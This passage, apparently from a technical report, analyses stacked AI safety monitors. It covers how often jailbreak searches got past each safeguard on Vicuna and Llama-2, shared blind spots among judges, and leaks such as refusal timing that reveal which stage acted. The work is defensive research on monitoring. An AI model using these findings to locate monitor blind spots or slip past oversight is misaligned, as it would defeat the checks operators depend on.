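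Difficulty thus explains most of the overlap, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory, though the exact share is hard to determine. In Yang's test, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang defined a miss and which other monitors the test used to measure difficulty. The rest could be a weakness that the monitors share or difficulty that the researchers measured badly.

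A phi close to 0.62 is far from zero, so these results don't show that the seven safeguards are independent. They show only that the overlap can't be attributed to particular combinations of safeguards using this test. Overlap caused by hard cases is just as harmful to an operator as overlap caused by similar designs, but replacing one of the monitors may not reduce the overlap from hard cases.

The six pairs that include the guard model had a phi of only 0.01 to 0.11, but phi can be low even when two monitors miss the same inputs, if one misses far fewer than the other. The search succeeded against the guard model on 3% of attempts and against the filter for improbable text on 72%. With those rates, phi cannot exceed 0.11, and this pair reached 0.11. As far as the rounded figures show, every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the filter. The guard model was valuable because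 it stopped so many attempts, not because its failures differed from the filter's.

#### Shared failures

To measure whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each one on the 800 shared inputs. Neither the early-layer probe nor the filter for improbable text blocked any input, so both passed on exactly what the unprotected model wrote. Their phi of 1 is therefore not evidence that they have exactly the same weaknesses, as it normally would be.

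The researchers found this by including the unprotected model in the comparison. If a safeguard changes nothing, attacks succeed against it on the same inputs as against the unprotected model, so phi between the two is 1. It was 1 for those two safeguards, 0.98 for the filter for unusual tokens and 0.94 for the middle-layer probe. Four of the seven safeguards therefore hardly changed which attacks succeeded. For the guard model, phi was 0.07.

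A high phi between two monitors can mean that neither is catching anything at its current threshold. It is weak evidence of how they would compare at a lower threshold. These figures come from only one of the three runs, so we don't know how much they would vary between runs.

On Llama-2, a monitor could block many inputs and still add little protection. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared inputs, but phi between its failures and those of the unprotected model was 0.965 because it mostly blocked inputs that Llama-2 would have refused anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295 inputs but gave more protection by this measure, with a phi of 0.52, because many of those inputs would otherwise have succeeded.

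#### The assembled stack

Finally, the researchers attacked complete stacks under a veto rule. They compared the results with a prediction based on the separate searches. The prediction counted a behaviour as getting through the stack only if it had got past every member individually.

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted success of the search | Measured success | Success against the strongest member alone |
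|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Filter for unusual tokens and vote over copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The search did better than predicted in every stack without the guard model. None of the four pairs was better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack improved on its strongest member by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. With Llama-2, the same six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with the predicted 1.3% and with 5.3% for their strongest member alone.

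Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the searches probably explains much of it. Two runs against the unprotected Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, and their phi is 0.62. According to the formula, both runs succeed on only

$$0.74^2+0.62\times0.74\times0.26\approx 0.67$$

of them. The same prediction method would therefore suggest that two safeguards that do nothing reduce success from 74% to 67%. This drop of 7 points is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. Requiring success in six separate searches gives luck even more chances to lower the prediction.

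Under either explanation, an operator who combines the results of attacks on each monitor separately will overestimate the stack's protection and should attack the assembled system instead.

Interactions between safeguards clearly did affect refusals of harmless prompts, which the researchers tested with fixed prompts and no search. At least one safeguard refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts when tested alone, so the stack was expected to refuse those 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The result was the same in all three runs. On 400 harmless prompts from another dataset, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the stack's actual rate was 99.5%.

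The jump from 60 to 83 probably comes from the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The added instruction made Vicuna more likely to refuse, and the altered copies could then tip the vote towards refusal. Monitors that only read an exchange cannot affect each other in this way. If they all read the same exchange under a veto rule, the stack refuses exactly the cases that at least one of them flags. A jump like this is therefore a risk mainly in stacks that also rewrite prompts or add instructions.

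#### How far the results apply

Both models are small and old, and the study covers only attempts made in a single message, so it provides little evidence about how often a current stack would fail. The finding that four safeguards hardly intervened also depends on their thresholds and on the search having prepared inputs against each of them.

The guard model makes the seven-member stack's results hard to interpret. It let through so few of the main search's attempts that the measured and predicted success rates differed by only a few cases in 300. The second search tried far fewer inputs but got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the main search. Testing with only the main search would have made the guard model look much stronger than it is.

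On Llama-2, the main search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours when the model was unprotected. Comparing the first two runs gave a phi of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run added comparisons of 0.24 and 0.17, lowering the average to 0.30. Eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards were above that average, so the conclusion no longer held. This kind of test works best when safeguards fail fairly often, so it is least informative about the strongest ones.

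The grading was noisy too. The automated grader changed its verdict on whether an answer was harmful in 4.7% of cases when it graded the same answer twice, and it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader agreed with it only moderately. One of the researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult answers by hand and found 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could easily hide small differences between pairs. The control fell to 0.59 when human labels were used where available, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

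### A procedure for a builder

A builder can measure shared failures directly if all the monitors can read the same stored exchanges:

1. Collect harmful exchanges of several types, including disguised requests, along with harmless ones. Do not take the harmful examples only from traffic that one of the monitors flagged, because that monitor will then appear to miss nothing.
2. Remove any text that gives away the label. In one of Yang's datasets, a judge missed 7 of 87 dangerous actions when it saw only the action, and none when it also saw a description written by a person.
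3. Decide what counts as a miss before looking at the results. For a streaming monitor, a flag that arrives after the user has seen the harmful text should count as a miss.
4. Run every monitor on every exchange at the threshold used in deployment, including exchanges that an earlier stage would have passed or stopped. Record which version of each model gave the verdict.
5. For prompts, also record what the model does without any monitor, to find monitors that block only what it would refuse anyway.
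6. For each pair, count the four outcomes in a table like the one at the start of this section. Report phi with its maximum, the joint miss rate, and the share of each monitor's misses that the other catches. Then count how often all the monitors miss.
7. Repeat the counts for each type of harm. A high phi across all types may come from one hard type, while a low one may hide a type that every monitor misses.
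8. Attack the assembled stack and run it on harmless exchanges as well.

The definition of a miss can change the conclusions. One of Yang's judges asked for human review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. This judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a request for review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Switching definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A request for review should count as a catch only if a person will look at the case in time to stop the action.

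Recording the model version matters because it can differ from the one requested. When Yang requested one particular model, a different version answered 50 of 112 batches, usually without notice. The substitution was much more common in one dataset than in the others, so its effects could have been mistaken for a difference between types of action.

If automated searches supply the test inputs, the builder also needs the control that Alotaibi and Ahmed used. Running the search at least three times against the unprotected model shows how much agreement arises without any safeguard, and how much that figure varies. Grading some of the same answers twice shows how much of the variation comes from the grader. In their study, the two sets of grades had a phi of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search.

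The builder can estimate the uncertainty in phi by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recalculating phi each time. Each draw should take all the wordings of a request together. Otherwise, 50 wordings of the same request count as 50 separate pieces of evidence, and the confidence interval comes out too narrow.

Good monitors need especially large test sets because they produce few joint misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 2% of harmful exchanges. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.04% of these exchanges, or less than one in 1,000. If the builder tests 1,000 harmful exchanges and finds no joint miss, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence. That is more than seven times the rate under independence, and it corresponds to a phi of about 0.13.

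## Choosing monitors whose mistakes differ

If two monitors miss the same inputs, a builder can replace one with a monitor that comes from another company or model family, is a different kind of judge, reads another signal, or acts at another moment. Most of the evidence on which changes help comes from language models that answered test questions or graded text, with nobody trying to fool them. This evidence is still relevant because the same kinds of models serve as output judges.

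### Individual and common errors

Averaging several judges' scores removes only part of their error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a common part *c*, which all the judges share, and an individual part *u*. If these parts are independent and the individual parts have equal variance, the error of the average of *J* judges has the variance

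$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging the scores of several judges tends to cancel their individual errors, because some judges score too high where others score too low. It doesn't reduce the error they share, which moves every score in the same direction. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 and each judge's individual error has a variance of 4. The error variance is then 5 for one judge, 2 for the average of four and 1.04 for the average of 100, and adding more judges can't bring it below 1.

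Disagreement between judges depends only on the individual parts of their errors, so it does not reveal the common part. If every judge gives a disguised request a low score, the request may be harmless or they may all have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the builder needs outside evidence, such as trusted labels. If people review only the cases on which the monitors disagree, they will never see a miss that all the monitors share.

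Repeated attempts make the remaining error more important. Afrin and Shihab consider a program that generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected largest error among the *K* averages is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of each average's error. An attacker who tries many wordings and keeps the one that looks most harmless is making a similar selection. In the example, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce *v* only from 5 to 1, which lowers the bound by a factor of 2.2.

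### How many votes a panel is worth

If *k* judges have equal error variances and an average error correlation of φ̄, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. The four judges in the example have a correlation of 1/5, so they are worth 4/1.6 = 2.5 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average phi between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

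$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

The formula applies to averages and is a rough guide for majority votes. Under a veto rule, a bad answer gets through only when every monitor misses it. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one pair in 25,000. By Yang's measure, which uses joint misses, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

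Kohli also reworded the instructions for all nine judges, which hardly affected the correlation. Asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

### Another company or model family

Choosing judges from different families helped little in Kohli's test. Pairs from the same family had a phi of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Only part of that drop came from having fewer judges. The seven that remained were also more correlated with each other than the full panel was, with an average phi of about 0.44.

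*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

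Coming from the same company raised this agreement by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. The same analysis implies that if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement would rise by about 14 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger one. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

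Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked directly at the effect of capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Their measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate models, κ equals phi. It rose with accuracy on both test sets. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

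Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If judges show the same bias when assessing harm, an output judge should differ from the model it checks as well as from the other monitors.

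*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the most recent comparison. Its judges had to choose the better of two answers, on 400 pairs from the general benchmark RewardBench and 300 from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the average error correlation, the effective number of votes and how often the majority was right.

| Judges | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
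|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20; 2.8 votes; 70.5% | 0.29; 2.3 votes; 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42; 1.6 votes; 88.2% | 0.32; 1.8 votes; 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56; 1.4 votes; 93.3% | 0.60; 1.4 votes; 68.0% |
| All six large models | 0.44; 1.9 votes; 90.0% | 0.41; 2.0 votes; 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19; 3.8 votes; 91.5% | 0.25; 3.1 votes; 71.3% |

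On RewardBench, the mistakes of large models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the Gemini models had with each other. The correlation between a large and a small model was only 0.07. Mixing the two sizes therefore doubled the effective number of votes, but the majority vote of all eleven models was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed group did best, though it led the small models by about seven pairs out of 300.

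A weaker judge's errors can have a low correlation with a stronger judge's simply because the stronger judge doesn't make most of the same mistakes. The large models were wrong on about 11% of RewardBench pairs and the small ones on 34%. With the correlations above, a small model would correct about 57% of a large model's errors, and a second large model would correct about 52%. But the small model would also be wrong on 33% of the pairs that the first large model got right, compared with 6% for the second large model. Under a veto rule, many of a monitor's extra mistakes would be false refusals.

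Some of the correlation between the best models may also come from wrong labels. Afrin and Shihab show that a wrong label looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of cases. Both judges would appear to be about 91% accurate, and their apparent errors would be correlated, with a phi of 0.51. Before replacing a monitor, a builder should have people recheck the cases that all the monitors seem to get wrong.

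### Another kind of judge

A decision model is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria, making 5,003 judgments on nine datasets.

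The researchers took each decision model's most confident mistakes, 12 from each of the seven datasets that used rating scales, and checked whether the language models repeated them. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's mistakes and 86.5% of the Decider's. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

This left little for a cascade to gain. The researchers kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. Such a cascade can beat the language model alone only if the decision model is confident and right on some cases that the language model would get wrong. With Jev, the best cascade had at most 14 such cases per rating-scale dataset. Even when the threshold was chosen on the test data, no cascade using these inexpensive models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. With Jev first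 and the threshold chosen on separate data, the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets.

On most of the datasets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half its cost. Shared errors make this saving safer, because the second stage would usually have repeated the confident mistakes that never reach it.

Jev's training data is secret, but the code for training the Decider used an OpenAI model to label some examples, which can spread errors from one kind of judge to another. The judges also used the same written criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed. Two monitors with the same written policy can likewise share its gaps, even if their designs are very different.

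### From grading to harm detection

The arithmetic of common errors applies to any task, and the warning about brand names probably applies to general-purpose models used as safety judges. Yang's two judges had a phi of about 0.43 when deciding which agent actions to block, which is within the range of these studies. The exact values are less likely to carry over. Most of the studies pool misses and false alarms, which a monitor's builder has to count separately. Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, but two yes-or-no monitors that are wrong about the same input always give the same answer. Attackers also look for inputs that the whole stack misses, so the overlap can be larger under attack than in ordinary tests.

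Specialised safety classifiers may also differ more than general models do. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 of them on harmful text inside long inputs and sorted their failures into five patterns. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed almost completely, others missed harmful text in the middle of the input, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was among those that performed well. A builder can use results like these, which could not be guessed from the companies' names, to pair a classifier that fails on long inputs with one that does not.

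### Internal signals and text

A probe and a text classifier use different evidence, so they are more likely to make different mistakes than two classifiers that read the same text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports this. It tested probes from four model families on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second dataset, OR-Bench, some probes had a smaller advantage, with scores ranging from 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64 for the classifier.

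The probes beat these text classifiers, but this does not show that they catch what a good language model misses. Their thresholds also transferred badly. At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench.

The best direct evidence for mixing types of monitor comes from the harm monitors described earlier. Google DeepMind's probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash missed fewer rewritten attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of Anthropic's probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers.

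There is also evidence against relying on the mixture. Wang and colleagues found that simple word-sequence classifiers did about as well as their probes, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes can miss risks they weren't trained on. The middle-layer probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed put around Vicuna also blocked none of the prompts designed to evade it. A probe is still a sensible first candidate to add to a stack that reads only text, since it needs almost no extra compute, but the builder has to measure whether it catches anything the other monitors miss.

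A model's written reasoning is also text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond monitoring that reasoning.

### Another moment in the answer

Checking at a different moment helps if new evidence has appeared by then. The recall figures in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card give a rough idea of how much it helps. The calculation below assumes that the overall recall figure counts a case as caught if either the prompt check or the answer check flags it.

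| | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both miss | Phi | Answer-check misses that the prompt check catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 0.39 | 50% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 0.82 | 4% |

The prompt check and the answer check complement each other well in biology, but in cybersecurity the prompt check catches almost nothing that the answer check misses. One possible reason is that often neither the prompt nor the answer shows whether the user has permission for the work.

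Monitoring at a different stage also leaves some weaknesses in place. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. The classifiers differed widely in their balance of misses and false alarms, and they had difficulty detecting encoded prompts. Checking later may not help with encoded prompts if the answer is also encoded.

### The selection rule

Company, design, signal and timing are only clues to which candidates are worth testing. The builder should add the monitor that catches the most of what the present stack misses, at an acceptable cost in false refusals. Let *p* be the share of harmful exchanges that the stack misses and *q* the share of those misses that the candidate catches. Under a veto rule, adding the candidate reduces the share of harmful exchanges that get through by

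$$p-p(1-q)=pq$$

Neither the candidate's overall recall nor its correlation with the stack determines *q* by itself. Suppose a stack misses 100 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the builder compares three candidates:

| Candidate | Recall alone | Phi with the stack's misses | Stack misses it catches | Harmful exchanges that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.76 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 70% | 0.07 | 60 | 40 |
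| C | 20% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Candidate B is the best addition, even though A has the highest recall and C the lowest correlation. The comparison is fair only if all three add the same number of false refusals, because a monitor that flags everything would catch all 100 misses. The builder should therefore run each candidate on harmless exchanges that the stack currently passes and set the thresholds so that all three flag the same share of them.

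The new monitor also has to check the exchanges that the stack passes, so it cannot come after a first stage that forwards only the exchanges it flags.

The misses can come from red-teaming, investigations of abuse and human checks of unflagged traffic. They should cover several types of attack, since one filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked every prompt from one automated attack and none from another. If a candidate catches 60 of 100 misses, its true catch rate could be between about 50% and 69%, so the builder should confirm the choice on fresh misses.

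None of these studies tests the rule on a deployed stack, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain once attackers adapt. After adding a monitor, the builder should have red-teamers attack the new stack, then test the remaining candidates on the exchanges that get through. Adding another monitor is no longer worthwhile once the best candidate catches too few of these exchanges to justify its false refusals, delay and computing.

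## Closing the gaps between stages and testing the whole

Monitors that make different mistakes can still let harm through if something goes wrong between them. For example, the first stage may not pass a case on, or text may reach the user while the next stage is still checking it. Staged attacks have beaten such pipelines. The table lists the main gaps from the operator's side.

| Gap | Sign | Remedy |
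|---|---|---|
| The first stage never escalates some kind of harm | Harmful cases turn up in a random sample of unescalated traffic | Add a second cheap detector, and escalate some traffic at random |
| The meaning is split between prompt and answer | A judge flags the two together but neither alone | Let at least one stage read both |
| The harm is spread over turns or accounts | One user, or a group of linked accounts, has many scores just below the threshold | Keep a running score, and check across conversations |
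| Text reaches the user before the verdict | Server logs show harmful tokens leaving before the flag | Hold back more text, or pause while a check runs |
| Refusals reveal which stage acted | The wording or delay is enough to guess the stage | Use the same message and similar delays for all stages |
| A stage times out or traffic bypasses it | Some released answers have no verdict from a required stage | Withhold the answer until every required verdict arrives |

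### Gaps that show up in tests and logs

Anthropic closed the second gap with a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. A builder can check for this gap by running a good judge on each harmful test exchange three times, on the prompt alone, the answer alone, and the two together. Suppose the judge flags 95 of 100 exchanges when it reads both halves together, but only 70 when it reads them separately. A stack whose monitors each read one half will then probably miss about 25 exchanges that a joint reading would catch.

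When harm takes many turns, even a weak monitor can help. OpenAI expects serious help with cyberattacks to need dozens to hundreds of turns. If a monitor caught only 10% of harmful turns and its errors were independent, a user would get through 50 harmful turns without a flag 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the monitor then misses turn after turn for the same reason. OpenAI therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. It also runs checks across conversations, and it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

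To check the release rule, the operator needs to record when each token of every answer left the server and when each verdict arrived. Comparing these times shows how much text the live system releases too early, including any released because of delays that a laboratory test would miss.

Refusals can also reveal which stage blocked a request. If a prompt check refuses within 20 milliseconds and an output judge takes a second, a user can tell from the delay alone which one acted. An operator can measure this leak by collecting several hundred refusals from each stage and training a simple classifier to guess the stage from the wording, the delay and the amount of text shown. With equal numbers of refusals from three stages, an accuracy well above 33% means the refusals leak information about the stage.

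Using the same message and a minimum delay for all refusals removes most of the leak. It can't disguise an answer that stops halfway, because the user has already seen it start. A vague message is also less helpful to people whose harmless requests the system has refused. The operator can still tell them which policy applies and how to appeal without revealing which stage refused the request.

The last gap opens when a monitor goes down, however accurate it is. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considers it worse for the model to answer harmful queries while its output classifiers are down than for a universal jailbreak to be publicly available. If the system returns an error instead, an outage is only an inconvenience, but the service then depends on every required monitor. With three monitors, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, the service is available 99.7%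 of the time. A simpler backup monitor with a stricter threshold can reduce the interruptions.

Operators should count timeouts separately for long and short conversations, because a judge that times out on 0.5% of exchanges overall may time out on a large share of the longest ones. Operators should also check every route to the model, since a new app or API endpoint may skip a stage. They can do this by sending a harmless test message through each route every few minutes, with every monitor set to flag it, and raising an alarm if any stage fails to record it.

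Logs alone don't reveal every fault of this kind. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes tests with faults injected into cascades of language models. Checks on the recorded events found 67% of the faults. Changing hidden parts of the system's state and rerunning a sample of the decisions raised this to 98%, and the slowest runs took only about 4 milliseconds each. The researchers knew how to inject these faults, so the share found would probably be lower for unexpected ones.

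### Auditing what the first stage lets through

The hardest gap to see is harm that the first stage never escalates. The second stage may work perfectly on everything it receives, but its results won't show harm the first stage missed.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on escalated cases alone cannot usefully bound the number of misses. Two services could have identical escalated traffic even if all the unescalated exchanges were harmless in one and harmful in the other. Someone who labeled only escalated exchanges could not tell the two services apart. The operator therefore has to label a random sample of the traffic that the first stage passed.

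If people label *n* randomly chosen exchanges and find nothing harmful, the upper limit on the true share of harmful ones, with confidence 1 − α, is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If reviewers find no harmful case in a sample of *n* exchanges, the upper limit on the harmful rate at 95% confidence is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In Anthropic's production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so out of a million exchanges it would let about 945,000 through. If reviewers label 3,000 of those and find no harmful case, the upper limit is about 0.1%, so the probe could still have missed up to about 945 harmful exchanges.

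Whether 945 is a lot depends on how much harm there is altogether. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a limit on misses says nothing about recall until the operator also knows how many harmful cases the first stage caught. Suppose people have confirmed 900 harmful exchanges among the escalated ones:

| Audit result | Misses still possible | Lowest first-stage recall compatible with this |
|---|---|---|
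| 3,000 labelled, one harmful | About 1,490 | 38% |
| 3,000 labelled, none harmful | About 945 | 49% |
| 10,000 labelled, none harmful | About 280 | 76% |
| 30,000 labelled, none harmful | About 95 | 90% |
| 100,000 labelled, none harmful | About 28 | 97% |

A small audit is of little use if harm is rarer. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the first stage missed all of them, an audit of 3,000 would still have a 73% chance of finding none.

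Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of labels needed to rule out *m* misses among *N* unescalated exchanges grows in proportion to *N*/*m*, even if the audit uses earlier labels to choose each exchange.

Concentrating labels on exchanges that scored just below the threshold often finds misses faster, but it can weaken the guarantee. Suppose 45,000 of the 945,000 exchanges scored just below the threshold, and the operator labels 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest. If neither sample contains harm, the combined limit is about 1,820 misses, nearly twice the limit from a simple random sample of the same size. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 900,000 low-scoring exchanges, which get fewer labels than they would in a simple random sample. It is better to measure misses with a random sample and use a separate, targeted sample to find training examples.

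Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise at least 80% of harmful exchanges, the limit has to be divided by 0.8, which raises it from 945 to about 1,180. A language model could label 100,000 exchanges at little cost, but the limit would then have to be divided by the model's sensitivity. That sensitivity is likely to be lowest on the cases that the first stage misses, because some harmful requests are hard for both to recognise.

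The sample must also cover the right traffic. When OpenAI uses past ChatGPT conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour, it includes only those from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. This is good for privacy, but an audit with the same restriction can't establish an upper limit on how much the monitors miss among other users, and people planning misuse may be more likely to opt out.

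Reports from outside the stack give a lower limit on the number of misses. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three researchers at Meta, works out the theory for content moderation. If reports lead the platform to confirm *C* distinct misses, and at most a share δ of those confirmations are wrong, there were at least (1 − δ)*C* misses. Reporters are not a random sample of users, so the count can't be used to estimate the total. The minimum is still valid, because low reporting only makes it smaller.

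Suppose an operator has promised at most 50 misses in a month, and bug hunters and investigators confirm 60 from that month. Even without a sample, the operator can tell that it has broken its promise, unless at least ten of the confirmations are wrong. It can't conclude from a small number of reports that it kept the promise. If the confirmed misses exceed the audit's upper limit on the number of misses, the operator should check the audit first, since its sample or labels are probably wrong.

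Once the operator has found this gap, there are several ways to narrow it. The most thorough is to run the second monitor on everything the first one *didn't* flag, and let either of them block. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives the average cost of this arrangement as

$$c_1+P(\text{first monitor does not flag})\times c_2$$

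where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two monitors. If the first monitor flags 5.5% of traffic, the second has to read the other 94.5%, so hardly any of the saving from a cascade is left. As under any veto rule, the false alarms add up too.

Adding a second detector that uses little compute is usually more practical. For the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers and an updated version of its older topic classifier. If any of them flags content, that content goes to the safety reasoner, so harmful content fails to reach the reasoner only if all of them miss it.

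An operator can also escalate a small share of the remaining traffic at random. Sending 1% of the 945,000 exchanges to the second stage adds 9,450 to the 55,000 it already receives, or 17% more work. This catches only 1% of the misses, but it continuously checks the first stage.

### Signals that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An audit describes past traffic, and a safety signal can hold up badly when the inputs change, as *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows. The paper examines whether AI agents remarked on malicious instructions hidden in material they had loaded. Harm followed in only 0.4% of episodes when the agent flagged the instructions, compared with 63% when it didn't. A builder could easily conclude from these figures that the agent's remarks would make an excellent monitor.

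But GPT-5.4 noticed the instructions more often in some formats than in others. Its flag rate was 22.6% in the comparison runs and 3.0% with a less favourable format, measured on runs that the researchers had not used to choose the format. They confirmed the drop with a simple word list, which did not rely on the language model that had judged the episodes.

The contrast between 0.4% and 63% may be exaggerated, because the same judge call decided both whether the agent had flagged the instructions and whether harm had occurred. Only one model showed the drop, because the others' flag rates were already at their lowest. Even so, the signal was always a poor candidate for a first stage. A flag was good evidence that the agent would avoid harm, but GPT-5.4 raised one in fewer than a quarter of episodes.

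Bhatti and Vaddina then estimated what would happen if a system switched to a fallback model whenever the agent stayed silent. The less favourable format increased harm with some fallback models and reduced it with others. How reliable a signal is doesn't determine how safe the system using it is, so the builder has to measure harm in the whole system.

They found a similar weakness in a classifier that used the text of a request to predict whether a model would give a harmful answer. Its AUROC was 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data, and 0.651 when they came from categories absent from the training data. A random split into training and test data would have hidden this drop.

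Shifts in the input can also disturb the escalation itself. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested cascades of two image classifiers. The small one kept a case if its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise passed it to the large one. The researchers then degraded the images with noise, blur, snow and other effects, and found three kinds of failure:

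- **The cascade escalates the wrong cases.** On a task with ten classes, the large model classified 84% of mildly noisy images correctly and the small one 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to its mistakes. The cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better routing could have recovered.
- **Both models fail.** On a task with 100 classes, severe noise reduced both models to an accuracy of less than 10%, so escalating more cases would not have helped.
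- **The cascade escalates too little.** When images got gradually worse over 30 frames, the share passed to the large model fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39% on the ten-class task. Accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. Meanwhile the predictions changed less from frame to frame, so the system looked *more* stable.

These were small image classifiers facing accidental damage, so the size of the effects will probably differ for language models. The mechanism should still apply, because any cascade that relies on its first stage's score has the same weakness.

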